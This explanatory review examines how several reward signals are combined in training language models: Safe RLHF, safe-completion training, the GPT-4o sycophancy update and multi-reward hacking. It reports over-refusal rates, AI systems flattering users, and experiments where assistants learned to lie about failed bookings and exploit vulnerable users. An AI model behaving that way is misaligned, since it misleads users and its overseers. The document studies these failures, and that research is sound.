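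Under Safe RLHF, the ranking in the table depends on λ. The unsafe answer beats the refusal when λ is below about 0.78, and the refusal beats the general information when λ is above 4. Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect in training when they compared their moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. They had GPT-4 judge the resulting models against the one they started from. Weights of 0.5 or less over-optimised helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more over-optimised harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier.

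This supports the idea that opposing criteria prevent the extreme strategies only if their weights are reasonable. It is weaker evidence that the multiplier λ has to change during training. Once λ settles, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, so a developer who fixed the weight at that value from the start would in principle have the same best policy. The multiplier's advantage may be that it finds a suitable weight without a search and adjusts it as the model becomes safer.

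Researchers ran the full method for three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of its replies to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45 percent afterwards. Human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's replies to the original's about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness. These gains cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new human judgements, and researchers added prompts that the previous version had failed on.

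Separating the criteria also made the crowdworkers' task easier. In Safe RLHF, they ranked each pair of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when giving a single overall preference. The reward and cost models could also learn from the same replies, which Anthropic's separate conversations had not allowed.

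A limit on average cost can still allow dangerous replies. Nine refusals with a cost of −1 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every reply but found this impractical in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

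### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this decision could depend on the wording of a request. They gave o3, a model from April 2025, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It answered the more neutrally worded request in full and refused the other outright. Safe-completion training instead bases the reward on the content of the reply, so rewording the request should matter less.

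The researchers tested the method by comparing two models they had trained, identical except for their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5, which differs from o3 in many other respects. Human reviewers rated replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI did not show the reviewers its policy on what counts as unsafe, so the ratings reflect their own judgement of what was dangerous.

| Comparison | Share of replies rated safe | Share of comparisons in which reviewers found the reply more helpful |
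|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

Safety held steady or improved slightly while helpfulness rose a lot. In the matched pair, safe-completion training also reduced by a third the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. The results were broadly similar when a language model graded replies to about 9,000 prompts from the same pool. The one exception was that the matched model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe than its counterpart when users openly asked for help with wrongdoing.

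The remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader judged that 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Yuan and colleagues didn't compare multiplication with other ways of combining the same two scores. Safe-completion training also starts with example answers that teach the model to give partial help or suggest alternatives, and it rewards indirect help, which the older training ignored. Any of these changes could explain the gain. The human comparisons matter more than the automatic grades, because the automatic grader's helpfulness scale favours the new method by giving a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

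Rewarding indirect help could bring back a version of the therapy problem. Suppose a polite referral scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.5. A direct answer to a harmless question scores 1 for helpfulness, so it earns 1 if the safety model correctly rates it as harmless. If the safety model wrongly gives it 0.3, the referral earns the higher reward. Multiplying the scores therefore discourages needless refusals only where the safety score is accurate. Still, *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives instead of simply refusing.

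### Measured rates of refusal

An average helpfulness score can hide over-refusal. When Meta increased the safety data in Llama 2's training from none to about 100,000 examples, the average score stayed level, but false refusals became more common. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 percent, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

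By 2026, some models had improved on both sides of the trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, usually responded harmlessly to harmful requests and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But the trade-off still appeared in coding tests related to cybersecurity, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, as Anthropic reported in June.

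How often users are refused also depends on filters outside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate classifiers redirected some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic executive said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, which meant rerouting some legitimate scientific and security work.

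How often this happened depended heavily on the requests. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no rerouting in more than 95 percent of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and that another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are weak evidence about the training reward, because the classifiers can block a request that the model would have answered well. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Fable 5's own replies to prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

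### Falsehoods that satisfy both criteria

A confident, inoffensive falsehood can score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas refusing everything lowers the first and complying with everything lowers the second. Suppose an assistant doesn't know the answer to a harmless question. An honest "I don't know" might score 0.2 for helpfulness and a plausible invention 0.9, with both scoring 1 for harmlessness. Multiplying the scores gives the invention 0.9 and the honest reply 0.2. Safe RLHF puts the invention 0.7 points ahead whatever the value of λ, because the two replies have the same cost. Llama 2's rule also ranks the invention higher unless the prompt is tagged as risky, in which case the two replies tie.

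Bai and colleagues found that their mixed reward model sometimes scored a fluent but wrong answer above an admission of ignorance. In one test, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation but says that there are 270 electors and that 250 are needed to win, when the correct figures are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher. On the whole test set it chose the better reply 86 percent of the time, but its three most confident mistakes were all of this kind.

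People had written both replies, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so its error may partly reflect unfamiliar material. Training also didn't make the assistants less truthful overall, and the larger ones improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the human judgements behind the reward had the same weakness. Bai and colleagues had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

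Agreeing with the user can exploit the scores in the same way. Lambert notes that preference data can reward support and confidence more than accuracy, which encourages models to endorse implausible claims, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Making helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more would not prevent this, because an agreeable falsehood lowers neither score. Preventing it requires a criterion on which such falsehoods score badly, such as a check against reliable sources. Bai and colleagues expected methods other than human feedback to teach honesty better.

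## Several social goals as one reward: the Sotopia-RL experiments

Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness usually score one reply at a time. In bargaining or persuasion, a remark's effect may not appear until several turns later, and a speaker must balance more than two goals. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for such tasks. Their reward averages scores for achieving a goal, maintaining a relationship and gaining knowledge, and they argue that using several scores reduces reward hacking. They also trained models on single scores, as Saleh and colleagues did with their small chatbots.

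### The Sotopia environment

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the environment, in which two language models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, two friends are camping when the temperature drops sharply. One wants to keep the only blanket, and the other wants to share it. A language model then scores each character on seven dimensions.

The table gives the scores from an example Yu and colleagues showed their human raters. In the example, Donovan persuades his friend Noah to watch a comedy and offers to buy him a tea.

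| Dimension | Range | Donovan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 9: Noah agrees to the comedy |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9: he responds naturally to Noah |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 2: he learns nothing new |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3: the friendship seems stronger |
| Secret-keeping | −10 to 0 | 0: he doesn't hint that he once released classified information |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0: he breaks none |
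| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | −1: he pays for the tea |

### Credit for single utterances

One score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks earned it. Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play both characters in 100 scenarios and then look back over each finished conversation. It rated how much each utterance had contributed to a dimension, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a large one. The reward for an utterance on that dimension is

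conversation's score × utterance's contribution

with the contribution rescaled to between 0 and 1. An utterance rated 2 out of 3 in a conversation that scored 9 for goal completion gets 6. The program then rescales each dimension to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset and averages the three. If the 6 becomes 0.6, and the same utterance has 0.8 for relationship and 0.1 for knowledge, its combined reward is 0.5.

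During training, the rest of the conversation doesn't exist yet, so a separate reward model learned to predict these rewards from the conversation so far. The policy first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, and reinforcement learning then trained it to raise the reward model's scores.

The trained model scored much higher for goal completion when GPT-4o rated utterances after seeing the whole conversation (7.81) than when GPT-4o couldn't see what came next (6.69). Giving every utterance the conversation's full goal score led to a score of only 5.61, below the 6.76 of the model that had only imitated GPT-4o.

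### Single dimensions and the combination

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 14 difficult scenarios with 10 pairs of characters in each. The imitation model played the other character, and GPT-4o was the judge.

| Reward | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Believability | Benefits | Secrets | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 9.01 | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
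| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 8.99 | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | 8.96 | 0.59 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 8.99 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Believability | 6.93 | 2.66 | 4.56 | 8.98 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 9.01 | 1.16 | −0.26 | −0.06 |

Training on the combined reward achieved more of the characters' goals than training on the goal reward alone. But the three components (goal, relationship and knowledge) hardly conflict, and Yu and colleagues call them correlated. Training on relationship alone raised the goal score as much as training on the goal itself, and each reward used alone raised the knowledge score. Goal-only training also left the relationship score unchanged, so the model had not learned to win by bullying the other character, an exploit that a relationship reward might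 block.

The gain more likely arises because, as in ensembles, averaging related ratings cancels some of their random errors. Yu and colleagues found that the combined reward varied less than its components, and they attribute the gain to a more robust reward model. However, when they used the reward models only to pick the best of several utterances by the imitation model, the combined one did slightly worse than the goal-only one (6.85 against 6.97). The advantage may appear only under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning, as expected if it comes from resisting over-optimisation, but both the gain and this shortfall could also be partly luck.

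The results for other weights suggest that the 0.60 gain over goal-only training was partly luck. Doubling the weight on the goal lowered the goal score to 7.05, below that of goal-only training. The four weightings tried for the three components averaged 7.39, which is 0.18 above goal-only training. On the full set of 90 scenarios, all four did at least as well as goal-only training, though one led by only 0.01. Adding believability as a fourth component with equal weight cut the goal score on the difficult scenarios to 6.30, worse than with no reinforcement learning.

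### Secrets outside the reward

The reward did not include secret-keeping, and the combined model was worse at it than the goal-only model, averaging −0.61 on the full set of scenarios compared with −0.06. If a critical leak scores −10 and everything else 0, the combined model had a critical leak in about 6 percent of conversations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because models trained with the other three weightings of the combined reward averaged between −0.74 and −1.31, while no model trained on a single dimension averaged below −0.12.

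Rewarding relationship alone or knowledge alone did not cause leaks. A confession might score especially well under the combined reward, since it can win sympathy, bring two characters closer and give one of them new information, but Yu and colleagues did not investigate this. They had left secret-keeping out because they considered it too task-specific.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) put all seven scores into the reward, with GPT-5 as judge and one model playing both characters. They also scored a model trained with the Sotopia-RL method, and found that every model's secret-keeping score was near zero. Their conversations were shorter, at up to five turns per character, which leaves less opportunity for a leak.

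Using all seven scores did not prevent exploitation. Jiang and colleagues report that training easily failed because of severe reward hacking unless they added other safeguards. Their models repeated instructions or mixed languages, and these turns still earned credit if the conversation ended well. One safeguard was a gate that set a turn's reward to zero if the turn failed a check by GPT-5. The experiment had no control trained on a single score, so it can't show whether seven scores were better than one, but it suggests that crediting individual turns prevents some exploitation that adding more scores does not.

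### Changing the partner and the judge

Yu and colleagues define reward hacking as improvement that depends on one partner or one judge, or that doesn't carry over to people. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a leaked secret would not count. They tested for it by changing the partner and the judge separately. These are the goal scores with five partners:

| Partner | Imitation model | Goal-only model | Combined model |
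|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The comparison across five partners is the paper's best evidence for its claim. Training on the goal score alone made the model worse with DeepSeek-V3 and no better with Qwen, so part of its gain depended on the partner. The model trained on the combined reward improved with all five partners. With Claude, however, it improved by only 0.17, and its average over all seven dimensions was lower than the imitation model's.

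The ranking also held when GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-72B replaced GPT-4o as judge. All five judges gave the combined model a higher score than the goal-only one, by 0.56 to 0.90 points.

Human raters found a much smaller difference than GPT-4o did. Four raters from within the group scored goal completion in 28 conversations per model, without knowing which model was which. They gave the combined model 5.89 and the goal-only model 5.80, a gap of 0.09 compared with GPT-4o's 0.60. If ratings vary by about 2 points between conversations, the standard error of such a gap is about 0.5. The raters gave 5.41 to a model trained with the older method from *SOTOPIA-π*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues, in which the model learns to imitate conversations that a language model has rated highly. The human ratings therefore weakly support reinforcement learning with credit for single utterances,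 but they don't confirm that combining dimensions helped. The raters also only read conversations between models, and nobody talked to the trained model directly.

Length may account for some of the disagreement. The combined model's utterances averaged 77 words, against 52 for the goal-only model and 37 for the imitation model. Yu and colleagues take the longer utterances as a sign that the model had not collapsed into short stock replies. But if all five judges shared the familiar bias towards longer replies, replacing one judge with another would not reveal it.

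### A tutor that gives away the answer

The conversations that Yu and colleagues publish all feature the combined model, so they don't show goal-only training going wrong. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, provide a clear example. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics tutor on conversations with a simulated student, another language model. After each conversation the student attempts the problem several times, and the tutor earns

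reward = share of attempts that are correct − λ, if any judge rejects the conversation

The judges are four runs of a language model, two checking whether the tutor gave away the solution and two checking its teaching style. When λ is 0, only the student's success counts.

One problem given to the λ = 0 tutor asks for the sum of all values of x that satisfy an equation with x in both the base and the exponent. The tutor says hello and suggests that they break the problem down together. In the same message, before the student has written anything, it works through every case, finds all five solutions and gives their sum, 3. The tutor's instructions told it never to reveal the answer. The simulated student can see the conversation when it attempts the problem, so it can copy the answer.

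| Reward | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that leak the solution | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Student's success only | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Both, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Both, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Both, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judges' approval only | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

A different language model measured the leaks, and a learned metric that was not part of the reward scored teaching quality.

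These criteria conflict when the tutor leaks the answer. A conversation with a leak that the judges catch gets a reward of at most 1 − λ, or 0.25 when λ is 0.75, so an approved conversation gets a higher average reward if the student then succeeds more than a quarter of the time. When only approval is rewarded, the tutor leaks little but helps less than it did before training. With the combined reward, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues still found shortcuts at low penalties, such as the tutor giving away part of the answer by asking "2+3=?". They have not tested the tutor on real students.

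### Simulated users with preferences

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes how, as simulated users have become more realistic, rewards have gone from one signal for finishing a task to a separate signal for each kind of user behaviour.

One example in that 2026 survey is *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, in which Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter agent to find the parts of a program that need changing from deliberately vague requests. The agent could question a simulated user who knew the full request and had preferences about how to be asked, such as getting all the questions at the start.

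The agent's reward is the sum of three parts. The first is its accuracy on the task. The second subtracts 0.5 for each question that would take the user real work to answer and 0.1 for each that the user can't answer, and adds 0.05 if every question is easy. The third subtracts points for ignoring the user's preferences and adds 0.05 for following them.

| Reward | Task accuracy | Sessions with low user effort | Preferences followed |
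|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Any part left out of the reward ended below its starting level, and including all three lowered task accuracy by only half a point. The pattern was weaker on a second task, web research. When the reward covered only the task, user effort still improved slightly, but the agent again followed fewer preferences.

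The scores for effort and preferences use much the same rules as the reward, so high scores partly reflect training on those rules. But Sun and colleagues found that the gains extended to eight kinds of preference the agent had not seen in training. They also report that, in a study with people on coding tasks, training with simulated users significantly improved real users' satisfaction.

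## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new signal added to a mixture of rewards

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear when correction or criticism would help them more.

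OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

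### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. This is a hybrid objective, like the 2019 conversation score, though OpenAI has not given its formula.

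The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. It also changed how the model used memory from earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

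OpenAI called this an "early assessment". The explanation, published a week after the release, did not say how the rewards were weighted or compare the model with one trained without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It is also unclear how new the ratings were. In its first statement, a few days earlier, OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the signals it already used to teach its models, and blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The statements could both be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way.

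### How a new component can upset a balance

A primary signal can lose its influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose a user with no business plan is about to put all his savings into a café. A candid reply points out the risk, while a flattering one calls him brave and tells him to sign the lease.

| Signal | Weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
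| Friendly tone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Thumbs-up (new) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Use of the user's history (new) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The total reward is the weighted sum of whichever signals are in use.

| Mixture | Primary signal's share of the weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixture | 67% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| With thumbs-up | 50% | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| With the user's history | 50% | 1.30 | 1.20 |
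| With both | 40% | 1.55 | 1.65 |

A developer who tested each new signal separately would find the candid reply ahead both times, even though the two signals together put the flattering reply ahead. The thumbs-up signal could put the flattering reply ahead by itself if its weight were above 0.75. The fourth signal stands for any second change that happens to favour flattery, since OpenAI did not say that memory had its own reward.

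Training magnifies these differences. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy under the old mixture lowers the ratio of flattering to candid replies by a factor of about 20 from the starting model. Under the new mixture, the best policy raises that ratio by a factor of 2.7. The primary signal penalizes flattery just as strongly in both mixtures, but the other signals outweigh it in the new one.

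*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result about messages that reveal a false belief. Light training makes a model agree with such beliefs more often if replies that agree earn a higher average reward than replies that correct them. Under heavier training, the comparison is between averages of exp(reward/β), which a few very high scores can dominate.

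For example, suppose every correcting reply scores 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 1. The agreeing replies average only 0.1. With β at 1, training makes agreement slightly rarer, as expected from the averages. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 300 despite the lower average, because the policy learns to give the one kind of agreeing reply that scores well.

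As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. To apply it, a developer would need some way to tell which of the users' beliefs are false.

### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch, who said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

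The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they relied on overall figures for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to its expert testers. It said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early testing. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, although it had said in its first statement that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

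### Training on simulated approval

A few months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from approval alone. The experiments started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training encouraged the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth. The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in 28 settings, including therapy-style chats, bookings, advice on risky habits and political discussion.

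Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use or theft when users wanted support for it. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and the assistant learned to tell them their booking had gone through. Training also increased problematic behaviour in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. In another run, half the users were vulnerable, and the only clue to which ones was whether their profiles suggested that they liked red or blue. The model learned to exploit the vulnerable users, who liked red, faster than it had when the notes mentioned gullibility.

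Standard tests mostly missed this. Scores on published sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed, and when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the starting model's. This makes OpenAI's good offline results less surprising. An A/B test that averages over all users would also have trouble detecting the problem, especially if the users who receive harmful advice are pleased with it.

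Williams and colleagues tried two ways of counteracting the approval signal. One was to mix in examples from two safety datasets. Even when these made up 75 percent of the training data, they reduced the harm only slightly, though they improved the benchmark scores. The opposing examples came from other conversations, as in Meta's experiment with heart emojis, so they did not lower the reward for a harmful reply to a therapy user.

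The other method used a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before they could count as good examples. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler exploit. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

The experiments used simulated users that the researchers had programmed to reward bad advice. They therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often it would learn the same thing from real users' ratings. They also don't directly test OpenAI's diagnosis, because no run combined approval with other reward signals in a single score.

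### Do people prefer sycophantic replies?

Real users' ratings seem to penalise candour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created several versions of an assistant by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 percent for the most flattering one.

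The researchers then had 398 people each use one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. The flattering versions did not get significantly better ratings than the version with no special instructions, which already tended to agree with users. On this evidence, ratings would discourage a model from becoming more candid, but would not necessarily make it as flattering as the April 2025 update.

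Larger collections of human judgements also show only a modest preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a dataset called Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right.

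The source of the judgements mattered most when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT are probably more like the Arena votes than the Community Alignment judgements, since both the ratings and the votes come from ordinary users of a public service.

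A reward can also favour agreement without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values and, separately, on criteria for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the first set and 36.9 percent with the second. Because the researchers picked values likely to produce this effect, the result shows only that a reward component with a harmless name can reward flattery.

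The same paper offers some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

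### Sycophancy before preference training

Models can be sycophantic before they are trained on human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

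The answer may depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models from five families. Even models without assistant training leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, especially if it supposedly came from a professor. But they mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training gave way more often. Yang and colleagues found that models without assistant training often gave way too, perhaps because some of the objections in that study included arguments and citations.

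Neither study tested a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, so these results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. They do suggest that such a reward would strengthen an existing tendency. This fits the formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which the effect of training is proportional to the share of replies that already agree with false beliefs multiplied by the share that don't. The effect would be zero for a model that never agreed with such beliefs.

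### A sycophancy score in GPT-5

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy when training its next major model, GPT-5, and used the score as a reward signal. In offline tests, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests on real conversations, the main model gave sycophantic replies 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

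This is the opposite of the April change, because the new component gives flattery a low score. The improvement is large, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a version trained without the sycophancy score. The offline test may also resemble the score used in training, in which case the results on real conversations are better evidence.

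## When adding rewards makes exploitation worse

OpenAI blamed the problems with its GPT-4o update partly on a reward it had added, but it published no comparison with a model trained without that reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained on correctness alone with models trained on correctness plus another reward. The extra reward often made the models much worse at getting the right answer. The tasks were mathematics and programming, not conversation. The damage was easy to measure because a program can check such answers.

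### Comparing answers within a group

Li and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models. It repeats four steps for each prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A program calculates the total reward of each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
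4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage rarer.

In symbols,

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the successful answer had earned 0.1 instead of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

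When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first and then calculate the advantage from the total.

### An easy reward and a hard one

To explain what goes wrong, Li and colleagues analyse a policy that can respond to a problem in three ways. If the added reward is for brevity, we can think of these as a bare guess, a worked solution and a useless reply that earns nothing. Two numbers describe the problem:

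- η, the compatibility of the rewards, is the chance that a response earns both.
- ρ, the primary success rate, is the chance that a worked solution is right when it doesn't earn both rewards.

The guess is always short and is right with probability η. The worked solution is short and right with probability η. Otherwise it is long, and right with probability ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are as follows.

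| Response | Right and short | Right only | Short only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Worked solution | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% |

If the training reward is the average of the two rewards, a response earns 1 for satisfying both, 0.5 for satisfying only one and 0 for satisfying neither. The guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, and the worked solution earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Training therefore favours the guess, which is right 10 percent of the time, over the solution, which is right 91 percent of the time. Even a developer who gave brevity a tenth of the total value would value the guess at 0.19 and the solution at 0.83.

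The gap in training reward is

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

or 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 here. It is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1.

The paper's first theorem extends this to every symmetric aggregation rule, which gives a response that earned only one of the two rewards the same total whichever one it was. The total must be higher for one success than for none, and at least as high for two as for one. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO then drives the probability of the guess to 1, even if the policy is initially much more likely to produce the worked solution. The proof follows the average update and ignores random variation in which answers the policy samples.

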